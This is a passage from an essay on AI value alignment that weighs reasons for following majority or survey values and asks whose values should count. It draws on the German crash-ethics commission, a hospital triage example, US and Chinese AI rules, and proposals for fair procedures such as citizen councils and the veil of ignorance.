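| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Nobody can tell from the votes which column applies. On factual questions, researchers can check people's answers, which are sometimes wrong. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, cite surveys in which the median respondent in rich countries underestimated the share of the world's children who are vaccinated. But nobody has a set of correct answers to check moral views against, and the vote would be unnecessary if they did.

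Real majorities also differ greatly from those in the theorem. If 10,001 people each had an independent 51% chance of being right, the correct answer would get between 50% and 52% of the votes about 95% of the time. When three quarters of people agree on a moral question, either they are much better or much worse judges than that, or something they share, such as a religion or a school curriculum, has influenced them all.

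A shared bias limits how much a larger crowd can help. Suppose people are right 55% of the time on six questions out of ten, but a common prejudice lowers this to 45% on the other four. The average person is right 51% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.51. With 10,001 voters, the majority is almost always right on the six questions and almost always wrong on the four, so it is right about 60% of the time overall. Adding more voters would not improve this.

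A defender can reply that people with different upbringings and interests are less likely to share a prejudice, so their agreement is better evidence. This is a good reply, and a reason to give surveys across many cultures some moral weight. But some biases may be common to everyone who takes part. For example, all the participants in the Moral Machine were human, and their strongest preference was for saving humans over pets.

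This defence also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which philosophers dispute. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, thinks designers can leave that dispute open. In practice a system can follow only people's beliefs about value, and there may be good reasons to follow a community's beliefs even if no moral facts support them.

### Consent and democratic authority

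When a town votes for a lower speed limit, the people who voted against it have a reason to obey it even if they still think it is a mistake. The reason is that the town needed one limit and everyone had an equal say. On this view, a public's values have authority over an AI system because the public has a right to decide, whether or not it decides well.

Kazeev and Phan object that majorities have often endorsed discriminatory rules, and that a fair process can produce a bad result. Someone who believes in democracy can agree with both points and still think that a fairly made rule binds people, as a speed limit does even if it is a mistake. The more serious problem is that a survey is not a vote. Nobody told the Moral Machine's users that their clicks would govern any car. There was no campaign, and nobody can vote the result out at the next election. Raters who compare a chatbot's replies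 have even less claim to speak for the public. Kazeev and Phan write that a system "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice follows whichever preferences happened to be sampled within the annotation budget.

Surveys could instead be used to prepare for a proper public decision. That would work, but the system should then follow the result because the public decided it, and the survey would only have informed that decision. Even a real vote has limits, since most democracies don't let the majority decide some questions, such as who may practise a religion. And consent in the strict sense covers only the people who gave it. If 80% of a town accept a new risk, the other 20% still haven't consented to it.

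### Satisfying preferences

People are usually better off when they get what they want, so perhaps a system does the most good by satisfying as many preferences as it can. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, set out the best-known formal argument for this, which comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that an AI system and all the people it serves make consistent choices under risk, so that numbers (utilities) can represent how much each of them prefers an outcome. Suppose also that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is, and that whenever every person prefers x to y, the system does too. Harsanyi proved that the system must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of the people's utilities:

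U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x).

He argued separately that the weights should be equal, because someone who did not know which of these people they would be should consider each possibility equally likely.

The proof is sound, but it does not show that everything people want is worth satisfying. Gabriel gives three kinds of preference that should make a designer hesitate. An addict may want what harms him. People also have preferences about how others live, such as whom their neighbours sleep with, and counting those would let a majority restrict other people's freedom. Finally, people adapt to hardship. A woman who has never had much may ask for very little, and a system that satisfied her wishes would help to keep her poor.

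Surveys may not even record the preferences that Harsanyi's argument is about. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine a survey in which most users say they would enjoy a chatbot that could produce copyrighted short stories. This is reasonable evidence of what they would enjoy, but they might answer differently if asked whether such a chatbot should exist, because they would then have to consider the writers. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that preferences collected for training go out of date as users and the world change.

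A common reply is to count only the preferences people would have if they were rational and well informed. This excludes many preferences based on mistakes, such as those of a patient who misunderstands a treatment, but Gabriel points out that a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone. The preference argument is most convincing where nothing else is at stake. For example, a user's wish for shorter replies is reason enough to keep them short.

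### Acceptance and trust

A good system helps nobody if people refuse to use it. Suppose automated cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, but an unpopular crash rule puts off a tenth of buyers. If the benefit falls in proportion, about 100 more people die each year. The crash rule might matter in only a handful of accidents, so a designer could have a strong moral reason to adopt a more popular rule even if they think it slightly worse.

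This argument closes Hume's gap with a moral premise that hardly anyone rejects, that it is good to prevent deaths. But it depends on a prediction about what people will do, and a survey of their values is only indirect evidence for that. People buy cars without agreeing with every decision the engineers made. The argument would also justify flattery if users insisted on it. Kazeev and Phan note that consumers have kept using media designed to capture their attention despite the harm it does. Trust is only worth having in a system that deserves it, so a popular rule that made cars more dangerous would win users' trust while putting them at greater risk.

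The reply is that designers can compromise within limits. Kazeev and Phan, who otherwise oppose following preferences, accept that users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. They would let the model write a persuasive pitch but not invent a customer's testimonial. That seems right. Acceptance can be a reason to choose one rule over another, but only when both are tolerable.

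### The German rule on crash victims

Germany has had to decide whether to follow a popular judgement about crashes. In 2016 its transport minister appointed a 14-member Ethics Commission, led by a former constitutional judge. Its members included lawyers, engineers, philosophers, a Catholic auxiliary bishop, managers from Daimler and Volkswagen, and the heads of the automobile club and the consumer federation. Its report, *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), strictly prohibits a car in an unavoidable accident from distinguishing between people by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution.

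Many survey respondents disagree about age and, like the Moral Machine's users, would spare the young. The first line of the argument is uncertain here, since most people chose equal treatment when Bigman and Gray offered it. But suppose a good survey found that most Germans wanted cars to spare the young. The four defences would still give that finding little force:

- As evidence of what is right, it is weak, because a common prejudice against the old would produce the same majority.
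- As an exercise of democratic authority, it does worse than the rule it opposes. The commission's members were unelected experts, but they answered to an elected government, which adopted an action plan to implement their rules in August 2017, according to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*. The report also paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving, as *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* recounts.
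- As a preference, it mostly concerns what should happen to other people. An old man's wish to survive surely counts for more than a stranger's opinion that he should not.
- As a condition of trust, it matters only if people would refuse to ride in a car that ignored age, and someone who leans towards saving children might buy one without a second thought.

The commission's rule also depends on a moral premise, so this does not prove the commission right. The commission refused to let a car kill one person to save several, relying on human dignity and on the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 judgment about the Aviation Security Act. The court held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would treat them as mere instruments.

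It was less strict about programming cars in advance to injure as few people as possible. It argued that this might be justifiable if the programming lowered the risk to every road user equally. Nobody knows beforehand who the victims will be, so such programming is in everyone's interest, much as vaccination is, even though it harms a few. The members could not agree about cases in which several people are already in danger and the car can save only some of them.

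A rule that spared the young would fail the test of equal risk, because it would make the roads safer for children and more dangerous for the old. Its defenders could answer that the rule treats people alike over a whole life, since everyone is young first and old later. That is true for someone born after the rule comes in, but not for a woman who is already 80, who would bear the extra risk without ever having had the protection.

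A better argument for considering age is that a child who dies loses more years. Many people accept this reasoning when allocating kidneys, but its merit does not depend on how many do. In 2017 the commission had a practical answer, since no car could yet reliably assess the consequences of a crash. If cars become able to do this, dignity will be the only remaining argument for ignoring age.

### Principles for people who disagree

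Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people could endorse despite their disagreement, rather than follow the majority or look for the one true moral theory. Even someone who had found the true theory could not convince everybody else of it, because reasonable people differ about how to live. Building it into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagree. Gabriel considers several ways of finding such shared principles.

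One possibility Gabriel discusses is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons. His main example is human rights, which one person may support because she thinks life is sacred and another because they reduce suffering. Agreement is widest on what nobody may do to a person, such as use violence against them, but these prohibitions give a designer little guidance about what a system should aim for. There is less agreement on what people are owed, such as health care. People can also seem to agree when they don't. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents, which found that the documents converged on five principles, including fairness, but differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them.

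A consensus is still a fact about what people believe, so Hume's question applies to it too. Gabriel can answer it because he starts from the moral premise that people are free and equal and that nobody may simply impose values on the rest. A designer who rejects this premise will not find the consensus binding, but few would openly reject it.

Another of Gabriel's suggestions is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles as if they did not know their own position in society or their moral beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Which principles they choose depends on how they make decisions under uncertainty. Suppose a car must hit either a child of 8, who would otherwise live another 70 years, or a man of 75, who would otherwise live another 10, and you have an equal chance of being either.

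- If you want the highest expected number of further years, you spare the child. That gives you 0.5 × 70 = 35 years, while tossing a coin gives you 0.5 × 35 + 0.5 × 5 = 20.
- If you want to protect whoever can expect the fewest further years, you toss the coin. The man can then expect 5 more years instead of none.
- If you want to protect whoever can expect the shortest whole life, you spare the child. He then lives to 78, and the man has already had 75 years. With a coin toss, the child could expect to reach only 43.

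All three choosers are impartial, but they disagree. Neuman notes that Harsanyi and Rawls reached different principles from much the same starting point.

### Standards that suit a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want standards that people could agree on, but separate ones for each kind of system. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general assistant should act as a good assistant would. A good assistant does not pretend to be certain about what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It considers the user's lasting values as well as the latest request, and it will not harm other people on the user's behalf.

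On their view, developers already do something like this but describe it incorrectly. When raters judge which of two replies is more honest or less harmful, they apply a standard rather than report which one they enjoyed more. Anna, the amateur writer, picked the reply that praised her story. If a developer had asked her which reply was more honest, she might well have picked the one that criticized it. A developer would learn more about how a good assistant behaves from that second answer.

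One worry is that standards for a role are also popular opinions. A hundred and fifty years ago, most employers would have said that a good servant never contradicts the master. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore do not accept a standard just because it is customary. They want the people affected by a standard to negotiate it, and they want it justified to each person in a way that none could reasonably reject. If people cannot agree, they can use separate systems, as long as nobody else is harmed much. When a system endangers others, as a car endangers pedestrians, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope people will at least agree on minimum safety standards.

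Kazeev and Phan reply that people with bad values may negotiate a bad standard. The requirement of a justification helps here, since the tenants of another religion could reasonably reject a rule that keeps them out. But the word "reasonably" is then deciding the case, and the negotiators may not agree on what is reasonable. (Who should be at the table is a dispute of its own.)

### A floor that majorities cannot lower

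Kazeev and Phan propose settling a floor before any negotiation, with one objective and three constraints. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, whether or not the user likes the answer. The constraints are factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and a system may not trade them for better results. For example, a medical chatbot may not exaggerate how well a drug works, even if doing so would get more patients to take it. Above the floor, a system should adapt to local conventions and to reasonable differences, such as how much a person should put family before career.

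Kazeev and Phan's case against majority values is weaker than it looks, because some of their evidence concerns what people do or observe rather than what they value. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt told the World Values Survey that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections. A Lebanese graduate who hates the practice would give the same answer. About 80% of the world's children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, but only about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. A system that copied parents' behaviour would endorse hitting children, while one that followed most parents' stated view might not. This fits Kazeev and Phan's claim that people aspire to better than they do, but it supports measuring values more carefully rather than ignoring them.

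Other examples are harder to explain away. In many countries, most people reject same-sex relationships, and Kazeev and Phan say that an AI system should not reflect this. But their floor does not rule it out. A system could be competent, accurate and honest while helping officials enforce a cruel law. The lawfulness requirement would not prevent this, because by lawfulness they mean mainly that authorities apply rules predictably and to everyone. They say that further safety limits on lawful but harmful behaviour should remain, but then the protection comes from those limits, which need a moral defence that the four items do not provide. The floor also does not rule out a car that spares the young, since it could do so accurately, honestly and, in a country that allowed it, lawfully.

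Critics also charge that the floor is a cultural choice, the product of the Western Enlightenment. Kazeev and Phan admit that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each item can be tested without relying on popular opinion: accuracy against the facts, competence against results, honesty against what the system itself represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably. They add that these qualities make almost any goal easier to reach.

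The reply partly succeeds. A test for accuracy can show that a statement is false, but not that a system should correct it at a funeral, where a family may prefer a kind story about the dead. Ranking truth above comfort is a value judgement, and cultures differ over it. Honesty also doesn't serve everyone's goals, since a swindler does better when his victims know less. Still, a value can begin in one culture and deserve support everywhere. Someone in any country who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together needs a true answer, and this is a better defence of accuracy than the claim that accuracy is neutral.

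### Who decides which reflection counts

Many of these positions give more weight to considered judgements, those that a person keeps after receiving relevant information, hearing reasons and reflecting. The philosophers Julian Savulescu, Christopher Gyngell and Guy Kahane (2021) developed a version for self-driving cars called collective reflective equilibrium in practice. It adapts Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts particular judgements and general principles until they fit together. In the collective version, policymakers compare survey results with several ethical theories and discard judgements that look like prejudice. The public's view has the most influence where the theories reasonably disagree.

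Under this approach, a preference for saving women over men would probably be excluded, because it is hard to find a serious theory that supports it. Theories disagree about age, however. One that counts years of life favours the young, while one based on equal respect does not, so public opinion could reasonably be the deciding factor. This is a sensible way to use surveys, because they inform the decision without dictating it. But somebody has to choose the theories and decide which preferences look like prejudice, and people with different moral views, such as a utilitarian and a bishop, would choose differently.

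The same problem arises when people do the reflecting themselves. Suppose Tom, the lawyer, thinks that heavy drinkers should wait longer for a kidney. A doctor explains how strongly addiction runs in families, and Tom changes his mind. Then a woman whose husband died waiting for a kidney describes the last year of his life, and Tom returns to his original view. Both speakers gave him true and relevant information. If the organisers had invited only the doctor, they would have reported that Tom's considered judgement favours equal treatment.

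Asking what people would think if they knew everything does not help much, because nobody can observe the answer and whoever builds the system has to guess. This problem applies to Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition, which is based on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that some changes in values are not corrections. A man who takes up the violin and comes to love chamber music has not discovered an error in his earlier taste, and there may be no fact about whether his earlier or later self judges better.

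Organisers also cannot avoid the problem by asking everyone to set aside their own circumstances. Neuman summarises critics of such impartiality, including the philosopher Iris Marion Young, who feared that the dominant group's outlook would pass for everyone's. A person who has to forget her race while deliberating may also have to forget what racism has done to her, which is some of the most relevant information the group has.

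Designers can at least find out how much the organisers' choices matter. They could have people with opposing views pick the speakers, vary the order between groups, and ask participants afterwards whether they stand by any change in their views. If differently run groups reach the same judgement, there is little need to worry about who ran them. If they do not, the designers should publish the disagreement instead of calling one result the considered one. They should also not treat a change of mind as the sign that someone has reflected, since a devout participant who hears every argument and keeps her view has considered it as much as one who gives it up.

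## Whose values should count

Before running any survey, a designer must decide whose values to count, which Baum calls the decision about standing. Even a designer who publishes disagreements must choose whose to include. A system's users have some claim to a say, as does everyone the system affects. Other candidates are experts, a country's public, humanity as a whole, the developer and the state.

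Suppose a hospital buys an AI assistant that reads nurses' notes in the emergency department and suggests who should see a doctor next. The hospital serves an old town, a large Muslim community and farm workers who come from abroad for the harvest. Medical facts determine most of the order, since a heart attack goes before a sprained ankle. But some women want to wait for a woman doctor, and the hospital has to decide whether they keep their place in the queue.

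It must also choose between two versions of the assistant. Version A overlooks more emergencies among patients who don't speak the local language, because the records it learned from include few such patients. Version B corrects this but is somewhat less accurate overall. Out of every 1,000 emergencies, 900 involve patients who speak the local language.

| | Overlooked among the 900 | Overlooked among the other 100 | Total |
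|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 18 (2%) | 8 (8%) | 26 |
| Version B | 27 (3%) | 3 (3%) | 30 |

### The user and the people in the queue

The assistant's user is the nurse at the desk. She has seen the patients and is responsible for the order they go in, so she has good reason to want an assistant that follows her judgement. But if her judgement is wrong, a patient suffers for it. For example, if she suspects the farm workers of exaggerating their pain, an assistant that learns from her choices will send them to the back of the queue too. Following the user is much easier to defend when Anna asks a chatbot whether to change jobs, because she takes most of the risk herself.

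The user whose values count may be the hospital's managers, who chose the assistant and paid for it, rather than the nurse. If they have promised to see most patients within four hours, they may want it to favour quick cases.

The hospital could instead count the values of everyone affected, because people who bear the consequences of a decision have a claim to influence it. However, some have more at stake than others. Compared with version A, version B raises the risk of a missed emergency by one percentage point for the 900 and lowers it by five points for the other 100. If all 1,000 voted in their own interest, version A would win by nine to one. If each vote were weighted by what the voter stands to gain or lose, A would still win, but by nine to five.

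*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk that draws on the philosopher John Broome's theory of fairness, argues that a fair procedure respects claims in proportion to their strength, which makes some randomness morally important. If two patients have claims of strength 3 and 2 to the only free bed, a weighted lottery gives the first a 60% chance and the second 40%. An AI assistant that always picked the stronger claim would turn away patients like the second in every hospital that used it.

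Before drawing lots, though, someone must decide how strong each person's claim is. A man with a kidney stone may be in agony but in little danger, while the woman beside him has no pain but a small chance of a stroke. The people in the queue will disagree about how much his pain adds to his claim.

### Experts and the public

Doctors know which symptoms are dangerous, and engineers know why version A fails, but neither kind of knowledge determines how many extra missed emergencies are acceptable in exchange for equal treatment. If the experts choose, they will have to rely on their own priorities, which may differ from other people's.

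*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) surveyed three groups to compare their priorities: 175 people who build AI, 755 crowdworkers, and 743 Americans whose age, gender, race, region and income matched the census. Removing inattentive respondents left 140 practitioners, 607 crowdworkers and 516 people from the census-matched sample. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values, rated values in particular settings, and said which of two conflicting values developers should put first.

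In the representative sample of the public, 76% chose safety as one of their five values, and more than 60% chose each of performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most values as less important than the public did.

Some of the difference reflects the practitioners' politics. About 52% of them leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the representative sample, and the researchers estimate that this explains roughly 27% of the gap over fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered a call on Twitter and the rest worked at one large technology company, so they may not be typical of people who build AI. After the researchers adjusted for background and setting, practitioners did not differ clearly from the public in how they traded fairness against performance.

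Overall, the representative sample was almost evenly split between performance and fairness. But participants across the three samples favoured performance in a system that predicts disease for a clinic, and fairness in one used for a bank's loans. In the questionnaire, fairness partly meant that a system works equally well for everyone, so the hospital could cite the clinic result in support of version A. However, participants saw no figures, and someone who prefers performance in general might change her mind on learning that it means missing 8% of emergencies in one group and 2% in the other.

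Jakesch and colleagues do not think agreement alone justifies a requirement. They suggest that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify any choice that goes against a widely held preference. This seems a good approach because experts could still overrule the public but would have to explain why.

A country's public has a stronger claim than the experts to decide what a public hospital is for, since it pays for the hospital and may need it one day. Researchers can also survey a representative sample of the public, as they did when 4,501 people in Estonia, Germany and Sweden rated 15 values for AI. Their answers fell into four groups: efficiency, protecting personal interests, monitoring for the sake of solidarity, and social diversity and sustainability. Diversity and sustainability were among the concerns shared most widely across countries. A hospital can learn from these results what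 people care about, but not how many missed emergencies they would accept for the sake of equality.

A national majority may also know little about what it is deciding. Suppose 80% of the country would send a woman to the back of the queue if she waits for a woman doctor. Most of that 80% would never ask for a woman doctor themselves, but one in five patients in the hospital's own district might. The farm workers would have no say in a vote among citizens. Even the World Values Survey would miss people who come only for the harvest, because of its six-month residence rule.

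### Asking the world

Developers sell the same models in many countries, so perhaps the values that guide them should come from humanity as a whole. That would require deciding how much weight each person's values get. Counting everyone equally would give India and China together more than a third of the total weight, while an equal share for each country would make one Icelander count as much as more than 3,000 Indians.

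Another question is how much people across the world agree on. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) examined what the 1,500 participants in the PRISM dataset wrote when asked to tell an AI how to behave. One researcher coded every answer by the values it mentioned. A second coded a tenth of the answers, and the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.49), so the study's percentages are approximate.

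Truthfulness was the only value that came near a majority, at 49%. Being helpful and friendly was next, at 23%. Some people who asked for truth wanted the consensus of experts, some wanted every side so that they could judge for themselves, and others wanted facts even if they were unpopular. If a patient in the waiting room asks the assistant whether a vaccine is safe, someone in the first group would want the medical consensus, while someone in the second might feel that the assistant was hiding something if it gave only that. One PRISM participant thought accurate replies about COVID vaccines were propaganda.

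People disagreed on some subjects. Of the 11% who mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say, 65% wanted them, 23% rejected them, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of the 15% who mentioned human-like behaviour, 57% wanted it and 33% did not. Some of those who did not want it found it creepy or feared that it would replace human relationships.

The values people report depend heavily on how the question is asked. Only 2% of the PRISM participants asked for privacy, but more than 60% of Jakesch and colleagues' representative sample put it among their top five values. The PRISM participants wrote about 40 words on average, without a list of values to remind them, and many may have taken privacy for granted. A designer who relied on the open answers would conclude that hardly anyone cares about privacy.

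Users' choices also did not always match their stated preferences. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked 50 of the conversations and found 12 replies that made factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases the user had picked the reply with the most mistakes. The models are from 2023, so the error rate is out of date, but users can still prefer a false answer when they don't know it is false.

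These participants also cannot represent humanity, because they were all English-speaking crowdworkers and few were from the Global South. The study therefore only partly avoids the sampling bias common in psychology research. Even a perfect sample would give the hospital only general values, such as truthfulness, which are not enough to choose between versions A and B.

### The developer

The company that develops an AI system has some claim to choose the values it follows, because someone there has to write the behaviour specification and a court may hold the company liable if its product does harm. Like any supplier, the company may also refuse work that it thinks is wrong. But nobody elected it, and it can affect far more people than most elected officials do. Even when OpenAI surveyed the public, its own staff made the final decisions.

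A public argument in September 2026 was partly about this power. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, had called for AI companies to "pace the frontier", and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had agreed. A company that slows down for safety puts its own judgement of the risks ahead of what customers would like to buy. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes two responses. Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, told the companies to go ahead but to stop presenting their motives as purely altruistic. He wrote that they faced huge liability if their products enabled a cyberattack, and that making models more reliable was "just giving customers what they want". Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people need "agents they can trust to reliably do what they ask".

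Sacks and Wang both describe alignment as a service to the people who buy or use a system. This works well when customers want what is good for everyone else, as they usually do. The hospital and its patients, for example, both want an assistant that catches emergencies. But if the hospital's managers asked for a feature that reports farm workers without papers to the police, the developer could save lives by refusing its customer, because workers who fear arrest may stay away when they are seriously ill.

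Anthropic gave the Pentagon a refusal of this kind. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) reports that Anthropic would not agree to a contract unless the Department of Defense promised not to use the company's technology for autonomous killer robots or domestic mass surveillance. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, objected to depending on one provider "who wants to insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". The department labelled the company a supply chain threat, and Anthropic sued. By late October 2026, Anthropic had asked a full appeals court to rehear its challenge, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026).

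Michael is right that dependence matters. A customer can ignore one supplier's refusal if ten others will do the work, but a refusal by the only supplier has much the same effect as a law. Still, refusing to take part is a smaller power than choosing how a system treats everybody. A developer can reasonably keep the power to refuse, as long as it announces its limits before a hospital comes to rely on its product. It has no similar reason to insist on version A or version B.

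### The state

A government can set one rule for every hospital and developer, and in a democracy voters can remove a government whose rules they dislike. But officials might use this power to promote their own opinions. China and the United States both now regulate the values of AI systems, in quite different ways.

Since August 2023, China has required providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". The twelve official values include democracy, freedom and equality as well as patriotism and harmony. *China's Draft Regulations On Human-Like AI* (Picozza, 2026) describes a December 2025 draft that applied the requirement to services such as companion chatbots and banned them from spreading rumours. The final rules took effect on 15 July 2026. Their announcement in People's Daily Online, *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), covers emotional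 manipulation and the safety of minors but not core socialist values. The omission probably makes little difference, because the 2023 requirement covers generative AI in general. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reports that enforcement has intensified this year, driven by the labelling of AI-generated content and new sector-specific rules.

In the United States, President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, sets out two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains "truth-seeking" as putting factual accuracy first and acknowledging uncertainty, and "ideological neutrality" as not manipulating responses in favour of an ideology. The White House budget office issued purchasing rules in December 2025 and gave agencies until March 2026 to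 update their procedures. The rules exempt national security systems, though the office encourages agencies to apply them there where feasible.

Agencies are still putting the order into practice. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, drafted a contract clause for AI. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft, partly over its "unbiased AI principles", according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The agency issued the clause around the end of September, according to Will's later article, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*. In October the Pentagon published its own contract language, which gives a contractor 15 business days to answer a written notice that a model seems to have violated the principles.

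The two countries' rules differ most in scope. A company that rejects China's values cannot offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, while one that rejects the American principles loses federal contracts but can sell the same model to everyone else. The American principles also sound less partisan than a list of socialist values, but officials still have to decide which replies are neutral, and the order's title shows which bias the White House was worried about.

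Suppose a US military hospital uses version A, and the assistant warns nurses that it overlooks more emergencies among patients who speak another language. One official may see the warning as a fact about accuracy, which truth-seeking requires the assistant to mention, and another may see it as favouritism towards a group. Under the Chinese draft, a companion chatbot that told patients about an infection on their ward could be judged to be giving a useful warning or spreading a rumour, depending on what the authorities thought. An elected government has a good claim to decide how a public hospital divides its resources, but no government has a comparable claim to decide what is true.

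### Those who cannot answer

All these candidates leave out some of the people and animals a system affects. Young children, unconscious patients, people not yet born and animals can't fill in a questionnaire, so they need a proxy to argue on their behalf.

A good proxy argues for what is good for the child, which may not be what the child would choose or what the proxy would choose for herself. She also needs evidence about the child's interests, no conflicting interests, and enough power to delay or change a decision. Someone else must be able to check her work, since the child can't complain if she gets it wrong. Parents often meet the first requirement better than anyone, but in an emergency department each parent wants their own child seen first. A paediatrician with no patient in the queue might be a better proxy for children in general. Older children can speak for themselves on some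 points, and an adult can later say whether the decisions made for him as a child were good.

Future people can't correct a proxy who speaks for them today until it is too late. An assistant that recommends antibiotics whenever an infection is possible protects today's patients, but it speeds up the spread of resistant bacteria, which will harm later patients. A proxy can't know those later patients' religion or politics, but she can be almost certain that they will want drugs that work. It is harder to say how much their interest should count. At an annual discount rate of 5%, one death today counts as much as about 11 deaths 50 years from now, and at a rate of zero they count equally. Surveying people alive now would not be a fair way to choose the rate, because they benefit from a high one.

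Animals can't answer questions about what they value, but their choices provide evidence. Hens will push through a heavy door to reach a nest, which suggests that nesting matters to them. A triage assistant hardly affects animals, but a system that controls the air and light in a poultry shed affects thousands of them. The farmer knows the hens well but profits from keeping them cheaply, so a vet whom the farmer doesn't pay would be a more credible proxy. She could measure the hens' injuries and choices, but people have to make the moral judgement of how much their suffering should count against the price of eggs.

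### Fair procedures

Since every candidate population leaves somebody out, several writers propose a procedure for choosing values instead. Gabriel and Keeling, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), reject as incomplete two common targets for alignment, following people's intentions and being helpful, honest and harmless. For example, an instruction to be helpful does not specify whether the triage assistant should help the nurse who wants a short queue or the patient who wants a thorough examination. They also argue that neither target adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it influences, who may hold very different values. They think systems should be aligned with whatever principles a fair process produces.

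If they are right, the hospital can't defend version A to a farm worker by saying that the nurses like it. It owes him a justification even though he neither bought the assistant nor uses it. But people who disagree about the two versions may now disagree about what makes a process fair, including whether his claim should count for more because he faces more risk.

The veil of ignorance is one candidate for a fair process. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies that tested it on 2,508 people. Participants who did not know their own position chose principles that favour the worst-off more often than those who knew it, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. The researchers attribute this to greater concern for fairness rather than to politics or attitudes to risk.

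Behind such a veil, a patient with an emergency would have a 2.6% chance of the assistant missing it under version A and a 3.0% chance under version B. She would pick A if she cares only about her own chances, and B if she wants to protect whoever is worst off, since B cuts the highest risk from 8% to 3%. The experiments suggest that the veil would move some people towards B, but they don't show that B is worth missing four more emergencies in every thousand.

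Human rights can limit what any of these groups may decide, so that no majority, developer or government could remove the farm workers from the queue, even by a fair vote. Gabriel also argues, in an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, that some AI systems must support citizens' rights, meet a standard of public justification and pay particular attention to the worst-off. In the hospital, the last requirement favors version B. But a list of rights alone does not settle the choice, because supporters of B can appeal to equal treatment and supporters of A can appeal to the right to life of the additional patients B misses.

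*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* suggests spending less effort on involving people in training a system and more on making it answerable to the people it affects. It takes as its model unelected officials, such as those in public health. People generally accept these officials' decisions because elected bodies indirectly oversee the officials, and because the officials can give reasons, which lets people object and seek redress.

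Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises on which treatments the health service should offer, works somewhat like this. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* explains that the institute publishes its reasons because people disagree about how to divide scarce resources and it has to decide on their behalf. The paper quotes the philosopher Norman Daniels, who wrote that "there must be no secrets where justice is involved". The triage hospital could publish the table above, say why it chose one version, and let patients ask for a second assessment. People who still disagreed with the choice would then know who was responsible for it and why. But patients can object only if they know that an assistant ranked them, and for someone with a missed stroke an appeal may come too late.

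Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, wants ordinary citizens to decide more directly. A council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years, after a three-month briefing, and choose three constitutions for AI models. Candidates would come from laboratories, research organisations, and members of the public who collected at least 100,000 signatures. Only models that follow one of the three constitutions would qualify for federal contracts. Companies could refuse to comply, but Frazier expects few to do so and thinks private customers would often prefer the same standard.

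The council would take the final choice away from the companies and the president, which is a gain for anyone who thinks neither should have it. But the members could only select from documents that others had written. A federal centre would assess those documents, and experts from government and industry would prepare the briefing, so lobbyists would have reason to target both the centre and the experts. About 13% of the time, a simple random draw of 100 people would include nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population. Foreign users would have no seat. A constitution general enough for every federal agency would probably leave the hospital to choose between A and B itself.

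In *Who is the public?*, Jessica Dai (2026) considers three groups whose feedback on AI could count: the people who use a system, the people who take part in studies, and anyone who wants to report a problem. Records of use show what people do in real situations, but not why they do it or what happens afterwards. Studies give researchers more control, but are less realistic. They typically pay up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and it is unclear how this affects who takes part. Dai points out that the choice of public also determines which concerns count as important.

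In the hospital, each method would reach different people. Records would show when nurses overrule the assistant, but not what patients think of it. A paid online survey would miss people working in the fields all day. A complaints line would be open to everyone, but those who speak the local language and know the system would use it most. The hospital should therefore use all three and compare the people it hears from with the people it treats. If patients who speak another language account for a tenth of emergencies and almost no complaints, someone should ask them what they think, with an interpreter, before the managers conclude that they are satisfied.
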